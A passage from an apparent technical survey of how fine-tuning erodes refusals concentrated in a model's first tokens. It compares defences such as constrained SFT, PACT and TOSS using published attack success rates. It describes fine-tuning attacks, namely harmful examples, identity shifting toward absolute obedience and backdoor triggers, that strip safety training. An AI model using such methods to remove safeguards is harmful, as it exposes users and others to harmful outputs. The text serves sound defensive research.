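E[ Σₜ Hₜ ωₜ ], with responses sampled from the model,

where ωₜ, as before, is the direction in weight space that makes token t more likely. Since ωₜ averages to zero after any prefix, each term is the covariance between the choice of token and the harm expected afterwards. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm unchanged, the gradient at that position is zero.

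When a response began with "I apologize, but I cannot", base Llama-2-7B rarely went on to respond harmfully, so later tokens had little effect on whether the response was harmful. Later tokens also have little effect after a harmful opening if the model is certain to continue it. Training then does not move the model towards recovering, even though the response is harmful.

This explanation ties the gradient to the point where the model decides whether to comply, which need not be early. Reasoning models, which deliberate at length before answering, may decide later. The formula also holds if a mathematics reward replaces harm, and whether a solution will be correct can still be undecided after hundreds of tokens. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which the later swaps accounted for more of the gain than the opening did.

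Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue instead that the training signal decays along the response. They say early tokens have shorter chains of dependency and affect all later predictions, while the signal from later tokens becomes diluted. On harmful requests, they measured a KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama 3.1 8B of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones. These measurements show the pattern but don't test the proposed cause. The mechanism is also doubtful for transformers, which use the same weights at every position and pass each token through the same number of layers.

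To support their account, Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, at every step of the response. With four harmful tokens supplied, the ASR fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while results on most general benchmarks changed by at most two percentage points. Pushing a model further from its base throughout the response can therefore restore refusals, whatever caused the original concentration.

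### Large changes and harmful ones

These divergence measurements don't distinguish useful changes from damaging ones. Wang and colleagues found the largest changes at the opening of the response, and supplying that opening alone produced most of the improvement in mathematics. A tight constraint on the first tokens during such training would therefore resist the most useful change. In Qi and colleagues' SQL and summary experiments, by contrast, a harmless switch from a polite opening to a direct answer came with a loss of refusals. Divergence measured on ordinary prompts would register only the harmless switch.

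Many large divergences concern formatting. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) searched for behavioural differences between models by finding the tokens where they disagreed most and sampling continuations from each. The search mostly found details such as different mathematical notation or the use of a Markdown heading, rather than more interesting differences in behaviour.

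Bach and colleagues likewise found that the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. They treat a high number of such tokens as a sign of incomplete safety training. But probabilities sum to one, so whenever two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. If safety training successfully lowers the probability of "Sure" after a harmful request, "Sure" becomes one of these tokens and the count rises.

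## Tighter constraints on the first tokens in supervised fine-tuning

If fine-tuning removes refusals mainly by changing how responses begin, a tight constraint on the first few tokens should preserve most refusals while letting the model learn the new task in the rest of the response. Qi and colleagues, who described shallow safety alignment, tested this idea with a loss they call constrained SFT. The loss suits companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, because they run the training and can choose the loss. It doesn't protect open models, since anyone with the weights can train them with ordinary SFT.

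### The loss and its gradient

Ordinary SFT minimises −ln π(yₜ | hₜ) at every token of a training response. The constrained loss depends on how far that probability has moved from its value under the starting model π₀, which here is a chat model with safety training. With ρₜ again for the token's log-ratio, ln(π/π₀), the loss is

−E[ Σₜ (2/βₜ) ln σ(βₜρₜ) ], with y from the training data.

The sigmoid σ and the log-ratio come from DPO, but there is no rejected response, and every token has its own term. The coefficient βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary SFT gradient for that token multiplied by the weight

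2σ(−βₜρₜ) = 2/(1 + R^β), where R = π/π₀ is the factor by which the token's probability has grown.

At the start of training, R is 1, so the weight is 1 at every position and the gradient equals that of ordinary SFT. Without the division by βₜ, a larger βₜ would also enlarge the gradient. This effect makes some of the token-weighted preference losses described earlier hard to interpret.

| Change in the training token's probability | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 2 |
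|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a tenth | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| Stays the same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubles | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Grows 7.4-fold (a gain of 2 nats) | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Grows 500-fold | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.00001 |

After a token's log-probability rises by 2 nats, the token still gets 90% of its ordinary gradient at β = 0.1, but only 4% at β = 2. How much a token can gain depends on its initial probability. If it starts at 50%, its probability can at most double, so it keeps at least 40% of its gradient at β = 2. If it starts at 0.1%, its probability has to grow 500-fold to reach 50%, and at β = 2 its gradient nearly vanishes long before that.

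The constraint therefore acts mainly on tokens that were unlikely under the starting model. These include the first words of a harmful answer to a harmful request, and the first word of a database query if the chat model would normally begin with a polite phrase.

### What the loss leaves unmeasured

For very small βₜ, the loss is the same as ordinary SFT's apart from a constant. For very large βₜ, it approaches 2 max(−ρₜ, 0), which is zero unless the training token has become less likely than it was under the starting model. Qi and colleagues prove that, if every token in the vocabulary sometimes follows each prefix in the data, this limit reaches zero only when the two models' distributions are identical, because one token can gain probability only if another loses it.

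Real fine-tuning data rarely meet that condition. Most prompts have a single response, so each prefix has only one next token, and the loss doesn't depend on how the two models divide the remaining probability. Suppose the starting model gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and the training response begins with "Here". If fine-tuning changes these to 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, the log-ratio of "Here" is still zero and the loss is unchanged, but the total variation distance between the models is 0.8 and the forward KL is 1.84 nats.

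Qi and colleagues also derive their loss from reinforcement learning with a separate KL coefficient βₜ at each position, the problem solved in the theory section. They assume that each training token is probably better than the average token the starting model would have generated. Substituting the optimal policy into that assumption gives two terms inside the sigmoid, βₜρₜ and βₜ times a KL divergence between the models' next-token distributions. They then drop the divergence, which is never negative, and optimise the resulting lower bound. But the dropped term was the only one that compared whole distributions, so βₜ in the final loss does not really set the penalty per nat of KL.

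The weight also never reaches zero or turns negative. If each prefix has one next token, the loss keeps falling until that token's probability reaches 1, as in ordinary SFT, so the constraint delays the change, sometimes for a long time, but doesn't rule it out. If a token starts with a probability of 0.001% and ordinary SFT would add 0.1 nats to its log-probability at each step, its probability would be 22% after 100 steps. At β = 2, it would be 0.006% after 100 steps and still only 0.02% after 1,000. In a real model, updates for other tokens change the same parameters, so the delay may be shorter.

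### Results on harmful and ordinary data

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on three datasets designed to undermine the models' safety training. The first contains the 100 harmful requests and answers used in their measurements of early change. The second, called identity shifting, is used to train the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to begin every answer affirmatively. The third, a backdoor dataset, contains 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another 100 that include a secret trigger phrase and are paired with harmful answers.

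The experiments also used three ordinary tasks: Samsum summaries, SQL queries and GSM8K school mathematics problems. The scores for summaries and queries measure word overlap with a reference answer, and the GSM8K score measures accuracy.

| Training data and measure | Llama-2, ordinary SFT | Llama-2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
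| Identity shifting, ASR | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor with trigger, ASR | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Samsum, ASR | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| SQL, ASR | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K, ASR | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Samsum, task score | 51.7 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| SQL, task score | 99.1 | 98.5 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K, task score | 41.7 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

Before fine-tuning, both models had an ASR below 2% on these tests. Against the three attacks, the constrained loss kept most of that safety in both models. It did only slightly worse than ordinary SFT on ordinary tasks, except with Llama-2 on GSM8K. Ordinary SFT raised Llama-2's accuracy there from 25.5% to 41.7%, and the constrained loss produced about three quarters of that gain.

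The results for ordinary data are little evidence of how well the constraint works on Gemma, because ordinary SFT barely harmed its safety. This may be because its learning rate was a quarter of Llama-2's. Ordinary SFT substantially reduced safety only for Llama-2 on Samsum and SQL. Part of the constraint's apparent benefit in the table for those cases came from warm-up, the gradual ten-step start described earlier, which only the constrained runs used.

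These tests also let the model begin its own responses. With β at 0.1 after the fifth token, training on harmful answers still teaches the model to continue them, so someone who supplies the opening words might get harmful answers more often than the ASR indicates.

The method adds little computation. The trainer computes the starting model's probability for each training token once and stores it, and training on the three ordinary tasks took only 5% to 7% longer. The method also requires no safety examples. Vaccine, an earlier defence that hardens a model before fine-tuning, left the ASR at 87.3% after training on the harmful examples, almost as high as with no defence.

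### Position weights against equal weights

The results so far compare fine-tuning with and without the constraint. To test whether the position weights matter, Qi and colleagues repeated the Llama-2 experiments with the same β at every token.

| Training data and measure | Position-weighted | β = 0.1 throughout | β = 0.5 throughout | β = 2 throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, ASR | 4.6% | 86.2% | 7.2% | 0.5% |
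| Identity shifting, ASR | 8.1% | 41.6% | 17.1% | 3.4% |
| Backdoor with trigger, ASR | 10.9% | 74.4% | 24.3% | 1.4% |
| Samsum, ASR | 3.2% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| SQL, ASR | 3.2% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| GSM8K, ASR | 2.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Samsum, task score | 50.1 | 51.7 | 49.8 | 42.5 |
| SQL, task score | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, task score | 37.4 | 39.4 | 34.8 | 2.1 |

A uniform β of 0.1 gives little protection against the attacks. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which constrains safety-related tokens instead of opening ones, similarly reports that a weak KL penalty over all tokens fails to preserve refusals. A uniform β of 2 is the safest setting against all three attacks, but it reduces GSM8K accuracy to 2.1%.

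That figure is far below the 25.5% the model scored before any fine-tuning. A constraint that held the model near its starting point should have kept accuracy at about that level. A high β on the training tokens evidently doesn't hold the model there, which fits the earlier point that the loss doesn't account for most of the distribution.

A uniform β of 0.5 is the strongest alternative to position weighting. Compared with ordinary SFT with warm-up, it achieves 97% of the position-weighted version's reduction in ASR on the harmful examples, 75% on identity shifting and 81% on the backdoor. Most of the protection therefore comes from a reasonably strong constraint, regardless of which tokens it applies to. Compared with the uniform β, position weights still cut the remaining ASR by about half on identity shifting and the backdoor, and they score 2.6 points higher on GSM8K.

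Only three uniform values were tested, but a finer search would probably not close this gap. A uniform β that matched the weighted version's 37.4% on GSM8K should lie between 0.1, which scores 39.4%, and 0.5, which scores 34.8%. Over that range, the ASR after identity shifting falls from 41.6% to 17.1%, still well above the weighted version's 8.1%. Unless results vary erratically between the tested values, no uniform β does as well on both measures at this learning rate.

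The advantage is largest on attacks, and identity shifting in particular trains the model to change its opening words. On ordinary data, the position weights make almost no difference to safety. For Samsum, the weighted version's ASR is 0.7 percentage points lower than with a uniform β of 0.1, or about two of the 330 test requests. For SQL, the difference is smaller.

A more serious gap is that the experiment had no control that applied the same strengths to other tokens, such as tokens 6 to 10 or five random tokens of each response. The opening tokens in these datasets were among the least likely under the starting model, so a high β on unlikely tokens might work equally well at any position. The ablation also covers only one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and its table doesn't report the spread between runs.

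### The part played by warm-up

The first update is the same as in ordinary SFT because the weight is 1 when training begins. If that update is large, it can damage refusals before the constraint has any effect. Qi and colleagues added the ten warm-up steps for this reason and tested each loss with and without them.

| Training data, ASR for Llama-2 | Ordinary SFT | Ordinary SFT with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
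|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Backdoor with trigger | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| SQL | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

On Samsum, the constraint alone did not lower the ASR, while warm-up alone lowered it almost as much as the two together. On SQL, either one alone was enough. A developer who fine-tunes this model on trusted, harmless data with warm-up therefore gains little from adding the constraint, which lowers accuracy on GSM8K by about four points.

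In the attacks, by contrast, warm-up alone did nothing against the harmful examples and little against the backdoor, so most of the protection there comes from the constraint. Adding warm-up to the constraint still cut the ASR on the harmful examples from 29.1% to 4.6%, but it didn't help against the backdoor. Against identity shifting, the constraint alone left the ASR at 69.6% and warm-up alone at 44.8%, but together they reduced it to 8.1%. One likely reason warm-up helps is that the 100-example datasets give only about 50 gradient steps, so a few large early steps can do much of the damage.

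Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, reached a similar conclusion about harmless data without using warm-up. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the ordinary instructions in Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches whose gradients they combined into one update. Better settings cut the ASR from 16.0% to 4.6% with no loss of general usefulness. Keeping a moving average of the model's weights during training reduced it to about 3%. They counted a response as safe if it contained a refusal phrase, which is a cruder test than Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

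Kim and colleagues also found that the choice of data mattered a great deal. The ASR was zero after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset. Safety loss from harmless data therefore depends partly on the settings and dataset, and a defence can look effective simply because the undefended run used poor settings.

### Replications on other models

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reran constrained SFT on three models with the original β values. Besides the harmful examples and Samsum, it used the unsafe part of BeaverTails, a 30,000-example dataset of questions and answers. It applied warm-up only to Gemma-3 and in a separate test on Llama-2. Each cell gives the ASR after ordinary SFT, then after constrained SFT.

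| Model | Warm-up | Harmful examples | BeaverTails | Samsum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | No | 87.8% → 25.2% | 62.5% → 37.8% | 22.1% → 20.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Yes | 87.3% → 6.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 95.1% → 21.5% | 63.6% → 46.4% | 20.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | Yes | 91.5% → 10.1% | 64.5% → 47.7% | 24.8% → 15.8% |

The Llama-2 figures closely match Qi and colleagues' own, both with and without warm-up. (An and colleagues write that warm-up makes the attack more effective, but in their results it makes the attack less effective.) The constraint also worked against the harmful examples on two newer models.

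The replication found weaker protection in other settings. On Samsum, ordinary SFT of Gemma-3 ended with an ASR of 24.8% despite warm-up, so the near-complete protection that warm-up gave Llama-2 doesn't carry over to every model. The constraint lowered this to 15.8%. On BeaverTails, it reduced the ASR by only about a quarter to two fifths, even for Gemma-3 with warm-up. BeaverTails is far larger than the set of 100 harmful examples, and a loss that slows each token's gain without stopping it should gradually become less protective over a long run. Differences in the content of the two datasets could also contribute.

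The result also holds with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Using LoRA on Llama-2, An and colleagues measured an ASR of 4.6% after constrained SFT and 76.3% after ordinary SFT.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, compared constrained SFT with six other defences, including their own. In their main tests, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K data mixed with harmful examples, which made up between zero and 20% of the total. The harmful score is the share of responses that a classifier marked as unsafe. On average across these mixtures, it was 23.1% for ordinary SFT and 17.8% for constrained SFT. Five of the other six defences did better than constrained SFT, and the best, Liu and colleagues' own, scored 8.4%. But constrained SFT had the highest average accuracy on GSM8K, 69.1%, and unlike several of the others it used no extra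 safety data.

The modest average understates how much the constraint limits the effect of harmful data. Raising the share of harmful examples from zero to 10% increased ordinary SFT's score on this measure from 15.1% to 27.6%. With the constraint, the score rose from 13.5% to 17.6%, about a third as much. The gap between the two methods was widest at the 10% share, where it was 10 points, and narrowed to about 6 points at shares of 15% and 20%. The constraint was also less effective with more training data. At a 10% share, its harmful score rose from 17.7% with 500 examples to 22.0% with 2,500, while that of ordinary SFT varied between 24.1% and 28.4% without a clear trend.

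Two other tasks show a drawback that did not appear with the summaries and queries. In SST2, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in AGNEWS, it classifies news items by topic.

| Task, with 10% harmful data | Harmful score, ordinary SFT | Harmful score, constrained | Accuracy, ordinary SFT | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.6% | 17.6% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
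| SST2 | 34.2% | 29.3% | 94.5% | 87.8% |
| AGNEWS | 31.0% | 29.2% | 90.3% | 84.1% |

On both classification tasks, the constraint lowered accuracy by more than six points. The correct answer is a short label, so the five tightly constrained tokens probably cover all of it, leaving no later tokens on which the model could learn the task freely. This doesn't explain why the constraint also protected safety less on these tasks than on GSM8K.

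An and colleagues raise a different problem with fixed positions. The high coefficients help most when harmful text begins the training response. In their tests, constrained SFT generally reduced the ASR by a smaller proportion when such text came later. They instead use the same β at every position and judge each token by comparing a safety-trained reference model with one that has lost its safety training. On the 100 harmful examples, this method held Llama-2's ASR to 2.1%, with or without warm-up.

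## Constraining safety-related tokens wherever they occur

An and colleagues' defence is one of several that identify the tokens carrying safety behaviour and constrain them, whatever their position. For a small β, it multiplies each training token's gradient by about 2a/(a + b), capped at 1, where a is the token's probability under the safety-trained reference and b is its probability under the misaligned one. A token that is ten times as likely under the misaligned model keeps 18% of its ordinary gradient, while a token that is equally likely under both keeps all of it.

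This rule does not use position, yet An and colleagues found that it mainly suppressed the early tokens of harmful responses. On such data, selecting tokens by content and selecting them by position give many of the same tokens. The two methods differ on harmless openings, which a position constraint restricts unnecessarily, and on harmful passages later in a response, which it barely restricts.

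### How PACT chooses its tokens

PACT, the method proposed in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, protects a fixed list of vocabulary items. To draw up the list, an aligned model answers harmful requests. At every position of its answers, the researchers compare its next-token probabilities with those of the base model from which it was made. The score of a vocabulary item v is the average gap:

d(v) = E[ p_aligned(v | h) − p_base(v | h) ], over all requests and positions.

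The 50 items with the highest scores become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten are "I", "'m", the comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". The list for Gemma-2-9B includes "cannot", "fulfill" and "request", but also "and", "is" and an asterisk.

Ordinary words score well because averaging over positions favors words that gain at many of them. If "cannot" gains 50 percentage points at one position of a 100-token refusal, its average gain is 0.5 points, half that of a comma that gains one point at every position. The score is also computed without harmless requests, so it can be high for words that an assistant prefers in any kind of answer.

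The researchers tested the list by changing the logits of its 50 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B while the model answered harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Adding 5 to a token's logit multiplies that token's probability relative to any unboosted token by about 148.

| Change at every step | ASR, safety tokens | ASR, random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Add 5 to the logits | 0.5% | 35.0% |
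| Block the tokens | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Boosting the safety tokens almost eliminated harmful answers, but random tokens are a weak control because most tokens are so rare that multiplying their odds by 148 changes little. Fifty tokens as common as the safety tokens would have been a better control, since boosting common tokens might also make the text incoherent, and incoherent text doesn't count as harmful.

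Blocking the tokens had a much smaller effect. When the model could not write "I" or "cannot", it still avoided a harmful answer to 58.5% of the requests, compared with 66.5% before. The safety tokens are therefore close to sufficient for a safe response, but often not necessary.

### A penalty that ignores the tokens' total probability

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty over the safety tokens to the ordinary SFT loss. To get the reference distribution, it multiplies the aligned model's probabilities by d(v) and rescales them to sum to 1 over the 50 tokens. It restricts the fine-tuned model's probabilities to the same tokens but doesn't weight them by d(v).

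If PACT rescales both models' safety-token probabilities to sum to 1, the penalty doesn't change when those tokens' total probability falls. Suppose that "I" and "Such" are safety tokens and "Sure" is not. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.08, 0.01 and 0.91. "I" is still eight times as likely as "Such", so the penalty stays at zero, even though the model now nearly always begins with "Sure". By contrast, the forward KL over all three tokens is 1.85 nats.

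The published equations show the rescaling only for the reference. If the fine-tuned model's probabilities were not rescaled too, the penalty would be at least 4.6 nats wherever that model gives the safety tokens 1% of the probability. The researchers report that the penalty stays small on ordinary task data, which is consistent with rescaling both. Adding a single entry for all other tokens combined would make rescaling unnecessary and require almost no extra computation.

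Refusals mostly survived anyway, as the results below show. PACT kept the safety tokens' average logits at the first four positions much closer to their original values than SFT did. This is only indirect evidence of their total probability, which depends on how these logits compare with all the others. One possible explanation is that a model computes every logit from the same internal state, so limiting changes in the differences among 50 of them also limits how much that state can change.

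The weights d(v) add their own bias. Because they apply only to the reference, the penalty isn't at its minimum when the two models agree. It pulls the fine-tuned model towards the highest-scoring safety tokens, which may be why PACT sometimes left a model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty to strengthen refusals rather than preserve them. It compares a model with a copy whose internal activations are shifted to make it refuse even harmless requests. The 50 tokens that stand out in the copy's refusals are less likely to reflect general assistant style. Training then sums p ln(p/t) over those tokens without rescaling, where p is the model's probability for a token and t is the copy's.

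This sum does respond to the total probability, but each term is lowest at p = t/e, so minimising the sum exactly would leave every refusal word at about 37% of its target. In practice, 100 harmful requests were enough to cut the average attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss of general ability. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%.

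### Correcting for harmful prefixes

Even an aligned model often continues a harmful answer once it has begun, so copying its predictions on harmful training examples does little to protect refusals after the first few tokens. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time without the user's request, using only the response so far, including any harmful opening, and mixes the logits from the two runs.

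The share given to the run without the request is

c = σ( I_fine-tuned − I_no-request ),

where I is the fraction of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A low fraction means that the model concentrates on a few refusal words, which PACT takes as a sign of confidence. With 50 tokens, the fraction lies between 0.02 and 0.9, so c can vary only between 0.29 and 0.71. The correction is therefore always substantial, even on harmless examples.

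PACT applies this correction in full to the first N tokens of the response, then decays it exponentially. It therefore weights tokens by position, but the weight controls the choice of reference rather than the strength of the penalty. Safety was stable for N from 8 to 128.

### PACT's results and the case against a global penalty

The main experiments used LoRA to train on 500 harmful examples from AdvBench mixed with 4,500 examples of an ordinary task. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the accuracy on the ordinary task.

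| Model and task | ASR: SFT | ASR: constrained SFT | ASR: PACT | Accuracy: SFT | Accuracy: constrained SFT | Accuracy: PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST2 | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AGNEWS | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
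| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 77.0% | 34.5% | 4.0% | 46.4% | 43.7% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

PACT was safer than constrained SFT in every row, usually at similar accuracy. It didn't always keep ASR as low as it was before fine-tuning, which was 7.0% for Qwen. The size of the advantage depends on the benchmark. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, Qwen's ASR after GSM8K training was 10.9% with constrained SFT and 9.3% with PACT.

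With no harmful examples in the AGNEWS data, ordinary SFT barely affected safety, leaving the HarmBench ASR at 8.0%. PACT lowered it to 6.0% but also reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. As with constrained SFT, the benefit appears mainly when the data are harmful.

The researchers argue that a weak global KL penalty fails to protect refusals and a strong one prevents the model from learning its task. To support this, they started with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary and added PACT's components one at a time, using Qwen on the AGNEWS mixture.

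| Version | Accuracy | ASR, StrongREJECT | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 28.0% | 69.0% |
| With weights d(v) | 89.2% | 18.9% | 23.5% | 51.5% |
| With the no-request reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| With position decay | 89.1% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 13.5% |

Choosing and weighting the tokens helped, but with these two steps alone PACT still did slightly worse than constrained SFT, whose ASRs on the same data were 16.9%, 20.0% and 45.5%. The largest gain came from changing the reference. A global penalty could also use the no-request reference, but nobody has tested that combination, so it isn't clear how much PACT's final result depends on its word list.

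The comparison also covers only one strength of the global penalty. Accuracy at that strength was within a point of ordinary SFT's 89.9%, which suggests the penalty could have been stronger without interfering with the task. The earlier experiments with constrained SFT are better evidence of a trade-off because they varied the strength of a uniform constraint, although their loss wasn't an ordinary KL penalty.

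### Holding the logits of a few refusal words

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a much shorter list, consisting of "I", "cannot" and "can't", which they took from the stock refusals of aligned models. Their method, safety token regularisation, adds a squared penalty to the SFT loss:

λ × (1/T) Σₜ Σₖ ( ℓ_original(k, t) − ℓ_fine-tuned(k, t) )²,

where ℓ(k, t) is the logit of safety token k at position t and T is the length of the sequence. Most experiments constrained only one of the words.

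Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 24% or 32% of harmful requests after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the instructions in Alpaca, depending on the number of trainable weights. Constraining the token "I" reduced these rates to 2.9% and 0.0%. When the training data consisted of 100 harmful examples, the rate fell from 62.3% to 0.0%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 47.3% to 13.5% when "I" was constrained, to 7.7% when "cannot" was constrained, and to 4.0% when both were.

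Constraining safety-related tokens does little harm to performance on the training task. In one test, doubling λ from 1 to 2 with "I" constrained cut the ASR from 2.9% to 0.6%, while the loss on held-out data rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. But Bach and Tran chose λ by validation and generally used larger values for riskier datasets, so a fine-tuning service would need some idea of which uploads were harmful.

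Keeping a token's logit fixed doesn't keep its probability fixed, because the probability also depends on the logits of competing tokens. Suppose "I" has a logit of 10, "Sure" has a logit of 8, and no other tokens are likely. The probability of "I" is then 88%. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "Sure" to 14, the probability of "I" falls to 2%, but the penalty on "I" stays at zero because its logit hasn't changed. PACT has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't detect a shift of all its safety tokens together.

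Constraining the logits of random tokens also made the fine-tuned model safer. Bach and Tran suggest that retaining any token-level information from the original model may help. If so, part of the benefit of constraining safety-related tokens comes from restraining the model in general rather than from protecting refusals. PACT's intervention test doesn't contradict this, since it changed the logits while the model was generating text and involved no training.

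### Removing risky tokens from the training data

Another way to protect safety is to leave certain tokens out of the loss. In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured where fine-tuning moved a model away from its safe starting point and towards a deliberately corrupted version. The largest shifts came in the first few tokens, where compliant openings replaced refusals.

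They then tested the effect of position by masking the first five tokens of every response in the loss. Compared with ordinary SFT, this improved safety on HEx-PHI but made answers worse on SlimOrca, a set of ordinary instructions. They concluded that masking a fixed position was insufficient, for two reasons. Many short answers begin with the important part, such as the chosen letter in a multiple-choice question, so masking removes what the model should learn. Some later tokens, including the seventh in their example, also moved the model towards the corrupted version.

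Masking is a crude way to test the effect of position, because it doesn't keep the opening close to its original distribution. Training on later tokens changes weights that also produce the opening, and no term in the loss counteracts this. A strong constraint on the first five tokens would counteract it once the opening began to drift.

The TOSS method trains two reference models, one on harmful examples and one on useful instructions. It scores each training token by its log-probability under the harmful model minus its log-probability under the useful one. It then drops the top-scoring 10% of tokens across the whole dataset, which can remove most of one response and nothing from another.

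The main dataset contained 90,000 ordinary examples and 22,000 harmful ones. GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary SFT, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SEAL drops whole examples, and TOSS-Pro repeatedly retrains the harmful reference on the highest-scoring examples.

| Method | Win rate, HEx-PHI | Win rate, SlimOrca | ASR, HEx-PHI |
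|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.0% | 50.0% | 87.0% |
| Random tokens dropped | 65.0% | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| SEAL | 68.8% | 57.4% | 73.9% |
| TOSS | 87.5% | 68.4% | 54.5% |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.8% | 68.9% | 43.6% |

Unlike the five-token mask, TOSS improved both safety and usefulness. But a model can have a high win rate against a badly damaged model and still have a high ASR. The true rate of harmful answers may be lower than the rate in the last column, because the researchers counted refusals by matching keywords. In one example, the TOSS model declines a request about lacing food with drugs by calling the user "little one" and suggesting games or a book instead. A search for stock refusals could easily miss that response.

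TOSS depends heavily on the quality of its harmful reference. When Li and colleagues trained this reference on 1,300 harmful examples, TOSS had a win rate of 69% on HEx-PHI with Llama-2. With 500 examples, the win rate fell to 44%, below that of ordinary SFT. Two rounds of retraining raised it to about 74% in both cases.

### Judging the text instead of its words

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) describes a constraint that depends on what the response has said so far. A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, reads successively longer parts of each training response. If it gives a part a probability v of being safe, the loss on the newest tokens is

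v × (SFT loss) + (1 − v) × λ × (KL divergence from the original model).

Safe passages therefore get ordinary training, while unsafe ones mainly pull the model back towards its starting point. The researchers compared this method, STAR-DSS, with constrained SFT on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After training on 100 harmful examples, the share of safe responses on HEx-PHI was 4.8% for ordinary SFT, 35.8% for constrained SFT and 72.1% for STAR-DSS. Simply discarding the examples the guardrail flagged gave 56.4%, so the guardrail accounts for much of the gain over constrained SFT.

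Protecting fixed positions worked poorly when the fine-tuning data mixed mathematics, harmful and safe examples. Constrained SFT scored only 8.0% on GSM8K, compared with 35.1% for STAR-DSS, and was less safe. In another test, the position-weighted defence failed when a harmless-sounding introduction longer than five tokens pushed the harmful text beyond the tightly constrained window. The guardrail still detected the change in content.

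### Making the opening easier to predict

Token position can also guide changes to the training data instead of the loss. *LookAhead Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a preview of the answer's opening to each training prompt. In one version, the preview is the answer's first six tokens. In the other, it is a neutral phrase, "Let's solve this problem.", which the method also adds to the start of the answer. Users' prompts after training contain no preview.

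The model can now copy its opening from the prompt, so the opening tokens start with a high probability and produce little gradient. On harmful requests, this reduced the fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the original model over the first four tokens. Divergence at tokens five to eight was about the same as with other methods.

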